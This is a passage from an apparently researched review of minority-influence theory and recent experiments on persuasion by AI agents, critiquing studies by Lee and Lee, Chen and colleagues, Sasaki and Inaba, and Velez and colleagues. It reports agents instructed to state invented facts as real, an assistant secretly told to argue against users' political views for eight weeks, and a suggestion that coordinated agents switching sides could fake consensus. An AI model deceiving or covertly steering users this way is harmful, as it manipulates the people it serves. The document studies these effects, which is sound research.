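Conversion theory predicts many of the same results as the leniency contract, but for nearly the opposite reason. Moscovici argued that people change because conflict makes them examine the dissenter's position closely, whereas under the leniency contract they change because politeness stops them from examining it closely enough. Alvaro and Crano cite as evidence for the leniency contract that students in the 1997 experiment produced few counter-arguments to the fellow students' message, and that they couldn't have reasoned from one issue to the other because they didn't know the two were linked.

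A 2008 experiment by Mucchi Faina and Pagliaro fits conversion theory better. Students considered a minority's proposal for a comprehensive final exam, and wrote down good outcomes that might follow from meeting with the minority, bad ones, or both. Those who wrote down both became more favourable to other measures that would make their course harder, but not to the exam itself. In this experiment, more thought was associated with more indirect influence. Both mechanisms could operate, leniency when people are barely paying attention and validation when they have to think.

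A persuasive AI should keep pressing if conflict causes the change, but not if leniency does, because a user who feels under attack will start to argue back. The judge in an AI debate seems closer to the students who listed good and bad outcomes, since the judge's job is to weigh both sides.

### Own-group dissenters and outsiders

The leniency contract applies only to dissenters from one's own group. Alvaro and Crano argue that, on questions of taste or opinion, people expect outsiders to disagree and can dismiss them without harming the group. An AI seems to be an outsider. If so, it would get no leniency, and we could not infer anything about its influence from the gun-control result. Some users may see an assistant they use all day as on their side without seeing it as one of their group.

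Outsiders could have an advantage on questions that have a correct answer, because they are less likely to share the group's blind spots. *Optimizing climate change communication* (Seyranian, Lombardi and colleagues, 2022) describes a 1994 experiment on this by Crano and Hannula-Bral. Participants learned that they belonged to a majority or a minority of students, and then answered hard questions alongside a partner. When the experimenters said that the questions had correct answers, members of the majority were influenced more by a partner from the minority. When the experimenters said that the questions were a matter of intuition, the partner's group made no difference to the majority. The partner was a computer program that gave consistently slanted answers, but participants believed it was another student, so the experiment is not early evidence about how people respond to AI.

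Seyranian and colleagues tested the same idea on climate change. Democrats and Republicans read the same text, which set out the evidence, proposed a policy, and named either a Democrat or a Republican as its author. Readers' attitudes toward climate change shifted more when the author belonged to their own party, especially when Republicans read a Republican author, who would have been in the minority on this issue. Their judgments of the claims' plausibility shifted more when the author belonged to the other party.

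The Republican result has another explanation that has little to do with leniency. A Republican who argues for action on climate change is speaking against the party line, and people tend to trust someone who has nothing to gain by what they say. The plausibility result is more relevant to AI debate, where judges decide what is true and the debaters are outsiders. But the larger effects on plausibility came from outsiders who spoke for a majority. So on factual questions, being an outsider may help an AI, but being alone in its opinion may hurt it. This would agree with the Italian study in which people resisted minorities more on facts than on preferences.

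### Resistance to later counter-arguments

A belief that someone has thought through should be harder to change. Robin Martin, Miles Hewstone and Pearl Martin tested this in *Resistance to persuasive messages as a function of majority and minority source status*. They gave participants a message attributed to a majority or a minority, then a second message that argued the opposite. Participants held on to their attitudes better when the first message was attributed to a minority, whether that message supported or opposed what they already believed.

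In a later pair of experiments, *Majority versus minority influence*, the same researchers left time between the two messages and varied the quality of the arguments. The minority's message produced more resistance than the majority's only when its arguments were strong. Attitudes changed by a majority returned to their starting point once participants read the opposing message.

A minority source seems to make people think through its arguments, and their views then change if the arguments are good. A consistent AI dissenter with a poor case therefore probably won't produce lasting change through consistency alone. This is mildly reassuring for AI debate, but experimenters usually call arguments strong because readers find them compelling, and a capable model can write compelling arguments for something false. A judge who has accepted such an argument after careful thought may also be harder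 to correct.

These experiments are also relevant to speaking order, because the counter-message arrived after participants had formed a view. In a debate, the opponent replies almost immediately, often before the judge has formed a view, so the judge may have less to defend. An adviser working alone has no such opponent, and anyone who corrects it later will, like the counter-message, arrive after the listener has formed a view.

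### How firm the delayed effect is

"Delayed change" can mean either that a change appears at once and lasts or, more surprisingly, that it is absent at first and appears later.

Butera and colleagues describe a 2003 study by Tafani and others in which either a majority or a minority proposed an unusual definition of a drug. More people openly followed the majority, but the minority had more effect on people's underlying idea of a drug, and that effect was still there ten days later. Since the effect was also present at the start, the study shows lasting change rather than delayed change. The afterimage experiment offers little evidence of delayed change either, because its later measurement came roughly a minute after the confederate left the room.

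The evidence for delayed change comes mainly from Crano and Chen's 1998 study and a few others like it. As Alvaro and Crano describe it, people later changed their minds about the original issue if they had first changed substantially on a related one. Researchers can't randomly assign people to change substantially on the related issue, so it is hard to tell whether the first change caused the second. Some people may simply have found the message more convincing than others did, and taken longer to admit it on the issue where they had already taken a stand. Alvaro and Crano describe the delayed effect as common but not universal, and say it appeared inconsistently in early research.

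Few researchers have looked for delayed change. Radmila Prislin (2022), in *Minority Influence: An Agenda for Study of Social Change*, counts 238 studies of minority influence up to 2011 and 33 more by the end of 2020. Most measured people's reactions only once, and Prislin describes even two measurements as rare. With only one later measurement, researchers can't tell when a change began or whether it was already fading. Prislin still cites the 1994 meta-analysis for the field's overall findings. Nobody seems to have published a replication of the delayed effect that was preregistered, meaning that the researchers committed to their hypothesis and analysis before collecting data. Most of the research dates from a period when samples were small and preregistration was almost unknown.

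It is therefore reasonable to expect indirect change from human dissenters, though not only from minorities. There is some evidence for lasting change, mostly where the arguments were good. Change that first appears days or weeks later is plausible, and a handful of studies support it, but it would be a mistake to assume that an AI that persuaded no one today has had a hidden effect. Follow-ups of AI persuasion could test this fairly cheaply, as long as researchers measure the related question more than once and choose it in advance, since afterwards they can nearly always find some opinion that moved.

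Most of the evidence for hidden change also comes from people who read a message alone. Prislin points out that in groups that must discuss a question and reach a decision, minorities have often changed opinions openly and on that question. Sarah Hutson-Comeaux, in *Majority and minority influence*, studied mock juries that began with four members on one side of a civil case and two on the other. Both the verdicts and the members' attitudes moved toward the faction that favoured "not liable". An AI that joins a group's discussion may therefore have a more visible effect than one that argues with a single reader, and its effect may depend heavily on which side it takes.

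## One dissenting AI agent among three

Experiments with steady human dissenters don't show whether people respond to a steady AI dissenter in the same way. Lee and Lee (2026) ran the most direct test so far in *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives*, putting one person in a group chat with three AI agents and varying how many of the agents disagreed with that person. People who faced a lone dissenter moved toward its view on factual questions, but the experiment can't show that the dissenter's steadiness was the reason.

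### The group chat

Lee and Lee recruited 127 adults in the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person discussed one value question and one factual question. The value questions were statements with no correct answer, such as "Customers must always leave a tip at restaurants". The factual questions were statements such as "Koalas belong to the bear family". Half of these factual statements were true.

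Participants first rated their opinion from −50 (strongly oppose) to +50 (strongly support) and their confidence from 0 to 100. They then read four rounds of messages from the agents and updated both ratings after each round, which gave five measurements per question. The software assigned each agent a side based on the person's first answer. All the agents ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

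Lee and Lee assigned participants at random to one of three conditions:

- **Majority** (41 people): all three agents opposed the person throughout.
- **Minority** (43 people): one agent opposed the person throughout, and the other two agreed with the person.
- **Diffusion** (43 people): the chat began as in the minority condition, but one of the agreeing agents changed sides in the third round and the other in the fourth.

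In the minority condition, the person was part of a three-to-one majority, much like Moscovici's participants, while in the majority condition the person was alone in their view, like Asch's.

The lone dissenter resembled Mugny's flexible minorities more than the confederates in the 1969 experiment, who only said "green". Its instructions told it to acknowledge the other agents' points and disagree respectfully. The agents also had to keep finding new reasons and concede something small before arguing their case again. Lee and Lee therefore tested a dissenter that keeps its conclusion while adding arguments, not one that only repeats itself.

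### Movement on factual questions

People changed their opinions much more on factual questions than on value questions. The averages below are estimates from Lee and Lee's statistical model, in points on the opinion scale.

| Factual questions | Majority | Minority | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance moved by the last round, in either direction | 39.5 | 28.5 | 24.2 |
| Net movement toward the opposing side after round 1 | 9.8 | 11.8 | 0.9 |
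| Net movement after round 2 | 10.1 | 13.0 | −0.3 |
| Net movement after round 4 | 16.2 | 13.7 | 8.4 |
| Switched sides at least once | 46.3% | 25.6% | 37.2% |
| Moved only toward the opposing side | 24.4% | 32.6% | 18.6% |

The majority moved people's opinions clearly further than the single dissenter did. By the last round, the difference was three quarters of a standard deviation (g = 0.75, 95% CI 0.22 to 1.28). But this measure counts movement in either direction, so it includes people who became surer of their original opinion as well as those who moved toward the agents' view. Net movement toward the opposing side was much more similar, at 16.2 points with a majority and 13.7 with one dissenter.

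Combining the two measures gives an average movement, across everyone in the majority condition, of about 28 points toward the agents and 12 points away from them. With one dissenter, the averages were about 21 and 7. Facing three opponents seems to have moved some people further toward the agents and others further away.

More people switched sides at least once in the majority condition, but the differences between the three conditions were not statistically significant (p = .139). With only about 40 people in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

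Lee and Lee put more weight on the share of people who moved only toward the opposing side, which was highest with one dissenter. They take this as a sign that a lone dissenter changes fewer minds but does so more consistently. The evidence is weak, since the difference is between 14 of 43 people with one dissenter and 10 of 41 in the other condition. They report no test of this difference, and a simple comparison of the two proportions gives a p-value of about .4.

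The diffusion condition is another reason for caution. Its first two rounds had the same design as the minority condition, with one dissenter and two supporters. Yet after those rounds, people in the minority condition had moved an average of 13 points toward the dissenter, while people in the diffusion condition had not moved toward it at all. Since both groups had received the same treatment, the gap is presumably due to chance. Across all 86 people in the two groups, the net movement was about 6 points, half the figure for the minority condition alone.

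Even those 6 points may not all be due to the dissenter. Lee and Lee had no condition in which people answered five times without any agents, or with three agents that agreed with them. Someone who starts near one end of a scale has more room to move toward the middle than away from it, so some of the drift could have happened without the dissenter.

On value questions, people moved only 15 or 16 points in every condition, and those who faced one dissenter ended up about 2 points further from it than they had started. This is the reverse of the Italian study, in which people were more open to a minority on preferences than on facts. This is probably because few people know much about how zoologists classify koalas, so they treat a confident claim about it as evidence. Most people have a view on tipping, and they can easily ignore one agent when the other two agree with them.

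Moving toward the agents did not necessarily make people more accurate. The agents took sides based on the person's first answer, so anyone who began with the right answer faced opponents who had to argue for the wrong one. An agent that had to oppose a true statement was instructed to present an invented fact as real. Lee and Lee don't report whether people's answers became more or less accurate. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports separate experiments in which an AI adviser that was always wrong still persuaded people 48% of the time when they got no feedback.

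### "Conversion-like" change

Lee and Lee write that dissent from one agent "showed potential for delayed but deeper attitude shifts", which they call "conversion-like". They acknowledge that a short experiment cannot confirm lasting change, but their data give little support even to the weaker claim of potential.

Most of the movement toward the lone dissenter happened early, reaching 11.8 points after the first round and 13.7 by the end. Net movement grew more in the majority condition, from 9.8 points to 16.2, but none of these trends over time was statistically significant. If either condition showed a delayed effect, it was the majority condition, where such an effect is least likely according to conversion theory.

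In a shorter paper on the same data, *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), Lee and Lee say instead that a lone dissenter slows people's change of opinion. This doesn't fit the data very well either. After the first round, people had moved almost as far with one dissenter (19.2 points in either direction) as with three (20.9). The difference grew later, which looks more like a smaller change than a slower one.

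After each question, Lee and Lee asked people whether social pressure had led them to give answers they didn't believe (compliance) and whether their actual belief had changed (conversion). Conversion theory predicts more compliance with a majority and more conversion with a minority. Neither rating differed reliably between conditions (p = .31 for compliance and p = .72 for conversion). People who were more accepting of AI in general reported more of both.

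These null results don't refute conversion theory, which allows that people may change without noticing. Lee and Lee used none of the methods researchers use to detect such change in studies of human minorities. Participants recorded every answer on the same slider with no other person watching, and answered no related questions. Each discussion took about 11 minutes, and nobody contacted the participants afterwards.

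The confidence ratings are harder to interpret, because a person can become more confident in either an old opinion or a new one. On factual questions, confidence rose by about 14 points with one dissenter, 22 with a majority and 28 when dissent spread. At the end, only the difference between one dissenter and spreading dissent was significant. The result for spreading dissent is somewhat worrying, because the agents that changed sides did so on schedule and were instructed to refer to points the dissenter had already made. Lee and Lee suggest that people may experience growing agreement as growing evidence even when the information is the same. If so, anyone who controls several agents could create that impression by having them switch sides one at a time.

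### Steadiness, allies and arguments

In Lee and Lee's experiment, the lone dissenter never wavered in any condition, and only the person's own supporters changed sides. The lack of an inconsistent lone dissenter is the experiment's largest gap for studying steady dissent, because that comparison made the 1969 experiment informative. People may have responded to the dissenter's steadiness or to the first thing it told them.

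Most of the net movement toward the lone dissenter came in the first round, which favours the second explanation. Between the first round and the last, average movement toward the dissenter grew from about 16 points to 21, while average movement away from it grew from about 4 to 7. Three more rounds of disagreement therefore added a net gain of only 2 points. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) did vary how persistent its agents were, but its participants were trying to agree on descriptions and had no dispute about who was right.

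It is also hard to say why a majority moved people further than a lone dissenter did. People in the majority condition faced three opponents instead of one, but they also had no allies, and Asch found that a single ally greatly weakens a majority's influence. They also read three agents' arguments against their view and none for it, whereas people in the minority condition read two agents' arguments for their view and one agent's against it. On a factual question each argument looks like evidence, so a person who weighed them all sensibly, with no social pressure, would probably move further in the majority condition.

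The experiment in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024) avoids part of this problem because its agents all voiced the same opinion, so nobody faced opponents and allies at once. People's opinions moved further toward the agents' position after a discussion with three agents than with one. But three agents can supply more arguments than one. An experimenter could isolate the effect of numbers by giving a lone agent the same arguments that the three agents would have shared between them.

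### How people judged the dissenter

After each discussion, participants rated the agents on qualities such as trustworthiness, competence and usefulness. They rated agents in the minority condition much higher than agents in the majority condition. On factual questions, the average trust rating was 4.8 out of 7 in the minority condition and 3.5 in the majority condition. Lee and Lee present this as evidence that people found the minority agent more trustworthy, useful and competent.

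The ratings don't show that. People in the minority condition rated the dissenter separately from the two agents that agreed with them, and Lee and Lee averaged the two sets of ratings. Half of the score therefore describes agents that took the person's side throughout the discussion, whereas every agent in the majority condition opposed the person. The gap could mean that people prefer agents that agree with them.

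In an exploratory breakdown by agent, participants trusted the dissenter slightly less than the two agents that agreed with them, but the difference was not significant. They may still have trusted a lone opponent more than one of three opponents. That would make sense if unanimous opposition looked staged, as some participants' comments suggest it did. One person in the majority condition said that the agreement "looked coordinated or scripted", and another complained that the agents "kept saying the same thing".

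Lee and Lee also report in the shorter paper that some people dismissed the agents that agreed with them as "yes-men" and saw the dissenter as more independent. This complicates the prediction that people will discount an AI's dissent as a product of its programming. Many users have learned to expect flattery from chatbots, so they may now be more likely to attribute an AI's agreement to programming than its dissent. They might then assume that an AI that contradicts them has a reason for doing so. Neither paper gives counts, so it is unclear how common this reaction was.

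When people explained what had influenced them, they cited evidence. One wrote of the agents in a factual discussion that "they quoted exact years and definitions". Vague or repeated disagreement struck people as stubborn. The comment closest to Moscovici's account came from someone who felt uneasy, wondered "why does it keep disagreeing?" and checked the facts before changing their answer. Persistence seems to have prompted that check. But the effects of persistence and information can't be separated from these comments, because the agents kept supplying both. The agents may also have made up some of the precise details that people found convincing.

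One participant in the majority condition felt safe with their final choice because "all AIs aligned with what I already thought", even though all three agents were supposed to be arguing the opposite. The participant may have changed their mind and forgotten their first answer, which would be an example of unnoticed influence, or the agents may have argued for the wrong side.

Every other member of the group in this experiment was also an AI, so being an AI couldn't single the dissenter out. It may matter more when the other members are people. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment with 24 groups in South Korea, each with three senior members and one junior member. In one condition, an AI system paraphrased the junior member's privately submitted views and posted them to the group. The senior members discounted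 these messages because they seemed non-human, and the junior members felt ignored even though the group had received their views. The programming explanation predicts this discounting, which here worked against human dissenters whose views the AI had only paraphrased.

### Dissent that breaks a majority

An AI that disagrees with a human majority can also reduce the pressure on a person to conform. Paul Ballot tested this at Utrecht University in a preregistered online experiment with 94 participants (*Advocatus DiaBOTli*, 2024). Participants faced a majority of confederates while a software agent either agreed with the majority or dissented from it. They conformed less when the agent dissented, a medium-sized effect that did not depend on their attitude toward AI or on whether the task was social or analytical.

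The agent's dissent did affect accuracy more on social tasks than on analytical ones. Ballot suggests that breaking a majority's hold and exerting minority influence may be separate abilities, and that only the second depends on the task. A dissenter can break a majority's hold just by showing that disagreement is possible, which lets the person return to their own answer without accepting the dissenter's. Ballot's comparison also changes two things at once, because an agent that dissents leaves the majority one voice smaller.

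*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) found a similar pattern when the majority consisted of AI advisers. Its 348 participants made predictions, such as whether a person with a given profile earned more than $50,000 a year, then saw advice from one or more AI advisers and could change their answer. On the income task, people who disagreed with a unanimous panel of three switched to the panel's answer 84% of the time. When one adviser dissented, people switched only 44% of the time.

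Each question had only two possible answers, so an adviser that dissented from a majority opposing the participant necessarily agreed with the participant, like the allies in Asch's experiments. People with such an ally changed their answers less often, whether they were right or wrong. When the majority of advisers was wrong, people with the right answer kept it 60% of the time if one adviser dissented and 21% of the time if none did. When the majority was right, people with the wrong answer corrected it 46% of the time with a dissenter and 90% of the time without one. Some of the difference may be due to the questions themselves, because Tsuchiya and Baba didn't control when the advisers disagreed, and advisers probably disagree more about difficult cases.

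Participants saw each adviser's opinion only once, so this experiment does not test persistence either. It does suggest another reading of Lee and Lee's minority condition. The two supportive agents may have weakened the dissenter's influence, much as Tsuchiya and Baba's dissenter weakened the majority's. A user alone with one persistent chatbot has no supportive agents, and might shift their judgment further than Lee and Lee's participants did.

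### An AI that would not be persuaded

In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, Sasaki and Inaba (2025) placed an AI dissenter beside the person as a fellow listener. One agent tried to persuade 480 people in Japan to eat more regular or better balanced meals. In three of the four conditions, a second agent called Yuu listened too and began by raising doubts. In two of these conditions Yuu accepted the advice in the third of five turns, and in the other it remained unconvinced to the end.

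Before and after the chat, people answered questions about their eating on a five-point scale. Those whose chat included an unconvinced Yuu changed their answers by 0.358 points less than those who talked to the persuader alone. An AI that steadily resisted another AI's argument seems to have made people more resistant to that argument too. People in the chats with Yuu also wrote more tentatively, with more phrases like "perhaps" and fewer statements that they wanted to change.

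The comparison is flawed because people who met the unconvinced Yuu had always chatted with it first about exercise, sleep or cleaning, to break the ice, while people who faced the persuader alone had no such chat. The icebreaker probably didn't reduce attitude change by itself, since people changed more after an icebreaker when Yuu went on to accept the advice. But it may have made people like Yuu more, and so take its doubts more seriously than a stranger's.

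A fairer comparison is between the two groups that had the icebreaker, where people changed 0.625 of a point more when Yuu gave in than when it held out. Of these experiments, this comes closest to comparing a consistent AI dissenter with an inconsistent one, and the result agrees with the 1969 finding that a dissenter loses influence by giving way. However, Yuu switched sides and stayed there, while the inconsistent confederates of 1969 only wavered. Its change of mind also amounted to a recommendation from a former doubter. People's acceptance of the advice rose sharply at the turn when Yuu gave in, which suggests that they were responding to its conversion as well as to the loss of an ally.

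Sasaki and Inaba may have drawn extra attention to that moment. Before the chat, participants had to pass a practice test in recognizing whether an agent had accepted an argument, and they rated their own acceptance at each turn only after the chat was over. The measure of attitude change also compared answers to different questions. The first questionnaire asked how often people ate three meals a day or whether they considered nutritional balance, and the second asked what they would like to do in future. Someone who had always wanted to eat better would appear to have changed even if the chat had no effect. Every condition used the same questions, so comparisons between conditions are still informative, but they only compare people's wishes a few minutes after the chat.

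## AI agents that keep their own wording in groups of 24

Lee and Lee's lone dissenters were all equally steady. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), Lin Chen and three colleagues varied steadiness by instructing some agents to keep their own wording and others to copy their partners. The group with persistent agents agreed less, although the agents' ideas appeared to spread. The players were only trying to settle on a description of a shape, so the results are about how wording spreads, and only indirectly about how people change their minds.

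### The description game

Each group had 24 players, some of them people and the rest AI agents. All the players saw the same tangram, an abstract figure made of seven flat pieces, in all 40 rounds. In each round, the software paired the players at random, and each player wrote one English sentence describing the figure. Partners then saw each other's sentence and a score for how similar the two sentences were.

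People earned money only for matching their partners. A player could call the figure a rabbit or a set of triangles, and the better choice was whichever description the next partner would also use. Chen and colleagues recruited 127 people from universities in China and told them that any partner might be a person or an AI, but not how many AI agents there were, if any. The agents ran on Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an image-reading model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Their default instructions were to score as many points as possible.

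Random pairing limits what this game can show about dissent. Each player had 23 possible partners, met each one fewer than twice on average, and had no way to recognize them. So nobody could notice that a particular agent had kept the same description for 40 rounds, or infer conviction from that, as conversion theory requires. A steady agent could influence people only by repeating its wording so that they kept encountering it. In a group with eight agents, a person was paired with one in about 14 of the 40 rounds.

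### Persistence, adoption and consensus strength

The similarity scores come from a small language model that turns each sentence into a vector, a long list of numbers. Sentences with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity, written "sim" below, is 1 when two vectors point the same way and about 0 when their directions are unrelated.

Persistence is the similarity between a player's sentence in one round and the same player's sentence in the round before:

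persistence(i, r) = sim(e(i, r), e(i, r − 1))

Here e(i, r) is the vector for the sentence that player i wrote in round r. A player who submits the same sentence two rounds in a row scores 1. Adoption is how much closer a player's sentence moves to the partner's from one round to the next, and is negative if it moves away. Consensus strength is the average similarity between players' sentences in the last round, across all 276 pairs in a group of 24.

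Persistence in this sense is narrower than consistency, because someone who writes "a rabbit" and then "a hare" has kept the same position but scores a little below 1. The players also never had to hold a position against objections, since they exchanged only descriptions.

The agents were steadier than the people even without special instructions. Both adopted their partners' wording more in the first 20 rounds than in the last 20, but the people changed more. Their persistence rose by 0.143 between the two halves, while the agents' rose by 0.059. The agents' sentences were also much more alike at the start than the people's, because the agents were all copies of one model. This gave them some of what Papastamou and Mugny call synchronic consistency. Because partners were anonymous, several copies of a model could pass for several people who had independently seen the same thing in the figure.

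### From three agents to eighteen

Chen and colleagues first varied the share of agents in the group. They also measured how far people moved toward the agents' opening descriptions and how far the agents moved toward the people's.

| Agents | People | Consensus strength | Who moved further toward the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 0.695 | – |
| 3 (12.5%) | 21 | about 0.75 | Agents, but not significantly |
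| 8 (33.3%) | 16 | 0.534 | People |
| 12 (50%) | 12 | about 0.59 | People |
| 18 (75%) | 6 | 0.725 | People |

Three agents seem to have helped the group agree, mostly by going along with the people. With eight or twelve, people moved further than the agents but not far enough to meet them, and agreement fell. With 18 agents, agreement recovered, but on a different kind of description. Common words included "rabbit" and "sit" in the group with three agents, and "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical" in the group with 18. The average score for how far a description compared the figure to something real fell from 0.80 to 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1.

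Part of the recovery at 75% comes from the number of pairs made up of two agents. In a group with 18 agents, these are 153 of the 276 pairs, and the agents had described the figure in similar terms from the start. Consensus strength could therefore be fairly high even if the six people never adopted the agents' terms.

A more serious problem with all of these comparisons is that each row describes a single group, as the numbers of people show. Groups of this kind can settle on different descriptions by luck, and a group where a catchy phrase happens to spread early will agree more than one without. The reported p-values are mostly below .001, but they are calculated as if the players were independent, when all 24 were influencing one another. They show that these particular groups differed, but not that the share of agents was the reason. The rise, fall and second rise in agreement needs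 to be tested in several groups at each share before anyone should rely on it.

### Agents that persist and agents that adapt

To test persistence, Chen and colleagues kept the share of agents at 33.3%, with eight agents and 16 people. They told the agents in one group to keep their wording, sentence structure and key words as close as possible to what they had written before, and to avoid a partner's expressions unless these fitted their own interpretation of the figure. They told the agents in another group to watch what their partner had written and reuse its phrasing. The agents in a further group had the default instructions but used a smaller and weaker model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

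The main outcome was a ratio of two kinds of influence:

- **Lexical influence** concerns words. The calculation takes every word that appeared in each of the last five rounds, goes back to the round where it first appeared, and compares how often agents and people used it over the next few rounds, adjusting for their numbers.
- **Conceptual influence** comes from the same calculation for clusters of descriptions with similar meanings. It is meant to capture the idea behind the wording, such as seeing the figure as an animal or as a collection of parts.

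Both run from 0, when only people used the word or idea early on, to 1, when only agents did. A ratio above 1 means the agents contributed more to the group's ideas than to its vocabulary.

| Eight agents among 24 players | Consensus strength | Conceptual-to-lexical ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Default instructions | 0.534 | 0.599 |
| Persistent | about 0.48 (9.6% lower) | 1.304 |
| Adaptive | No significant change | 0.342 (42.8% lower) |
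| Default instructions, weaker model | 0.725 | 0.462 |

Persistence more than doubled the ratio, and Chen and colleagues conclude that rigid agents dominated the group's ideas while making agreement harder. The lower agreement is plausible, and it counts against the agents having won people over. If most of the 16 people had adopted the agents' description, the group would have agreed more.

The ratio is much harder to interpret, because it can rise when lexical influence falls. With the default instructions, lexical influence was 0.607, which puts conceptual influence at about 0.36. The ratio would reach 1.304 if conceptual influence rose to about 0.79 while lexical influence stayed the same, or if lexical influence fell to about 0.27 while conceptual influence stayed the same. In the second case, the agents would have lost influence overall.

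The calculation also counts everyone's sentences, including the agents' own. If eight agents describe the figure as an arrangement of triangles for 40 rounds, that idea will be present in each of the last five rounds even if no person adopts it. Some of the agents' apparent dominance could therefore come from agents repeating themselves. How far people moved toward the agents would be a better measure of influence on people, but Chen and colleagues report it only for the different shares of agents, not for the different instructions.

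Committed minorities of human confederates have succeeded in a similar game. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with 194 people in ten groups of 20 to 30. Random pairs earned money when both people gave a pictured face the same name. Once a group had settled on a name, confederates began to push a different one and never gave in. When confederates made up less than 25% of the group, on average only 6% of the others were using the new name at the end. Most of the others switched when the share of confederates was 25% to 31%. In one case, the difference between failure and success was one confederate.

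The persistent agents were above that threshold, at a third of the group, but their group ended up further from agreement. Two differences between the games could explain this. A name either matches or doesn't, so once enough partners use the new one, a player loses money by keeping the old one, whereas a description can match in part, which gives people less reason to switch completely. Centola and colleagues also brought in their confederates after a convention existed, and all of them pushed the same alternative. The agents were present from the first round, and each kept its own description, even if those descriptions were much alike. In both games, people had a reason to change their wording even if they didn't believe the new wording was better.

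Chen and colleagues attribute the weaker model's lower influence to its unstable wording. It couldn't keep to one description from round to round, so the people in that group could converge among themselves without a consistent alternative drawing them away. This is plausible, but the smaller model presumably differed from the larger one in other ways too, such as how well it described the figure. The group with adaptive agents also raises a doubt. If the larger model's firmness had disrupted agreement, instructing the agents to copy their partners should have restored much of it, but the instruction made no significant difference. It may not have changed the agents' behaviour much, since they already had a reason to match their partners, but this is hard to check because the results don't include the agents' measured persistence and adoption under each instruction.

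### Early adaptation and later firmness

From these comparisons, Chen and colleagues conclude that the most influential agents adapt early and hold firm later. Adapting early is supposed to give an agent common ground with the group, which agents that persist from the beginning never establish. Holding firm later is supposed to let it keep and extend its influence over what the group finally says, which agents lose if they go on adapting.

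No agent in the experiment was instructed to do this. The persistent agents were told to persist in all 40 rounds, and the adaptive ones to adapt in all 40. The default agents became somewhat firmer over time, but their ratio was less than half that of the persistent agents. Constant persistence therefore did best by the paper's own measure of influence, and the case for a balance depends on also valuing agreement. A direct test would have some agents copy their partners for 20 rounds and hold firm for the next 20, while others did the reverse.

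The conclusion resembles Mugny's finding that flexible minorities persuade better than rigid ones, except that his flexible minorities never gave up their position. Butera and colleagues also mention a few studies in which people moved away from a minority that was rigid and seemed dogmatic. The lower agreement around persistent agents doesn't show that this happened here, because stubborn agents would lower the average even if they drove no one away.

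Early adaptation is closer to an older idea from leadership research. Edwin Hollander argued in 1958 that people who conform to a group's expectations earn "idiosyncrasy credit", which lets them deviate later. In a 1949 study of Hungarian nursery children, the older children who led groups of younger ones most successfully followed the group's habits first and then introduced small variations. But this credit depends on people remembering who earned it, which the anonymous pairing ruled out. If early adaptation helped the agents, it probably did so by keeping their wording close enough to other players' for people to borrow it. People said they were more willing to adopt a description when it resembled their own.

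A user in a one-to-one chat would see the whole sequence. An AI that goes along with the user for ten messages and then refuses to change its position might seem to have listened first. It might also seem to have changed its mind for no reason. The inconsistent confederates in the 1969 experiment lost nearly all their influence because they gave that impression.

### Wording that people attributed to AI

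After the game, each person reviewed nine of their rounds, taken from the beginning, middle and end. For each, they guessed whether their partner had been a person or an AI, and rated from 1 to 5 how willing they were to adopt the partner's description. In groups where agents made up half the players or fewer, people were less willing to adopt wording they attributed to an AI. Across the four mixed groups with default instructions, people rated descriptions they attributed to an AI 0.46 points lower, after adjusting for the description's length and its similarity to the person's own wording and to the group's.

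This fits the prediction that people discount an AI's dissent, but the causation could run the other way. The ratings varied with who people thought had written a sentence, not with who had actually written it. Someone may have assumed that a machine wrote a stiff sentence about polygons because they disliked it. *Mind the Gap!* (2025), a study of AI-assisted persuasive writing, cites research in which people often failed to recognize AI-generated content and rated it lower only once they knew its source. Chen and colleagues could separate dislike of the wording from dislike of its source by showing people identical sentences labeled as written by a human or an AI.

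In the group with 18 agents, the preference reversed, and people were more willing to adopt wording that they attributed to an AI (p = .010). That group had only six people, so one or two of them could have made much of the difference. Most of their partners were agents, and copying the agents was the best way to earn money. People in this group also agreed less with the final description than people in the group with three agents did.

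Adopting wording because everyone else uses it, without much liking it, is closer to compliance than to conversion. Nobody checked whether the habit lasted. The experimenters could easily have done so by showing people a new figure afterwards, with no partner and no payment, and seeing whether they described it as an animal or as a set of triangles.

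## AI persuasion measured over weeks and months

The experiments with groups of AI agents collected people's final answers soon after the last message, so they would have missed any later change. Other researchers have followed up with people weeks or months after a conversation with a persuasive AI. The AI's influence faded in the largest of these follow-ups, and it didn't clearly grow in any of them. This is somewhat against delayed conversion, but it doesn't show whether consistency matters, because nobody compared an AI that kept its position with one that wavered.

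### Eight weeks of remarks in passing

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied an AI assistant in everyday use. They recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, and had them use a custom-built assistant for four weeks to get used to it. They then assigned 3,160 of them at random to three groups:

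- **Stealth** (1,422 people): for eight weeks, a hidden instruction told the assistant to argue against the person's view on universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening.
- **Control** (1,106 people): the assistant had no such instruction.
- **Single conversation** (632 people): the assistant had no such instruction, but at the end of the eight weeks these people had one chat with a bot that openly argued against their view on basic income.

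The hidden instruction moved people 0.034 standard deviations toward the assistant's side (about 0.05 points on a five-point scale), while the single open conversation moved them 0.36 (about half a point). Velez and colleagues treated one survey question as a vote on paying every adult $1,500 a month. They estimated that the hidden instruction would shift the vote by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

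This poor result seems to be weak evidence against steady dissent, because most people barely encountered any. The assistant had the same side to argue for eight weeks, but its instructions allowed only one or two sentences on basic income per conversation, and none if the topic didn't fit. Only 60% of the stealth group ever had a conversation in which the assistant mentioned basic income, and the group averaged about two such conversations each. Only 44% had one in which it argued its assigned side, and those people averaged about 2.7 such conversations. The sentences about basic income typically came to 54 words per conversation, so these people read perhaps 150 words on the subject in eight weeks, compared with 212 in the open chat.

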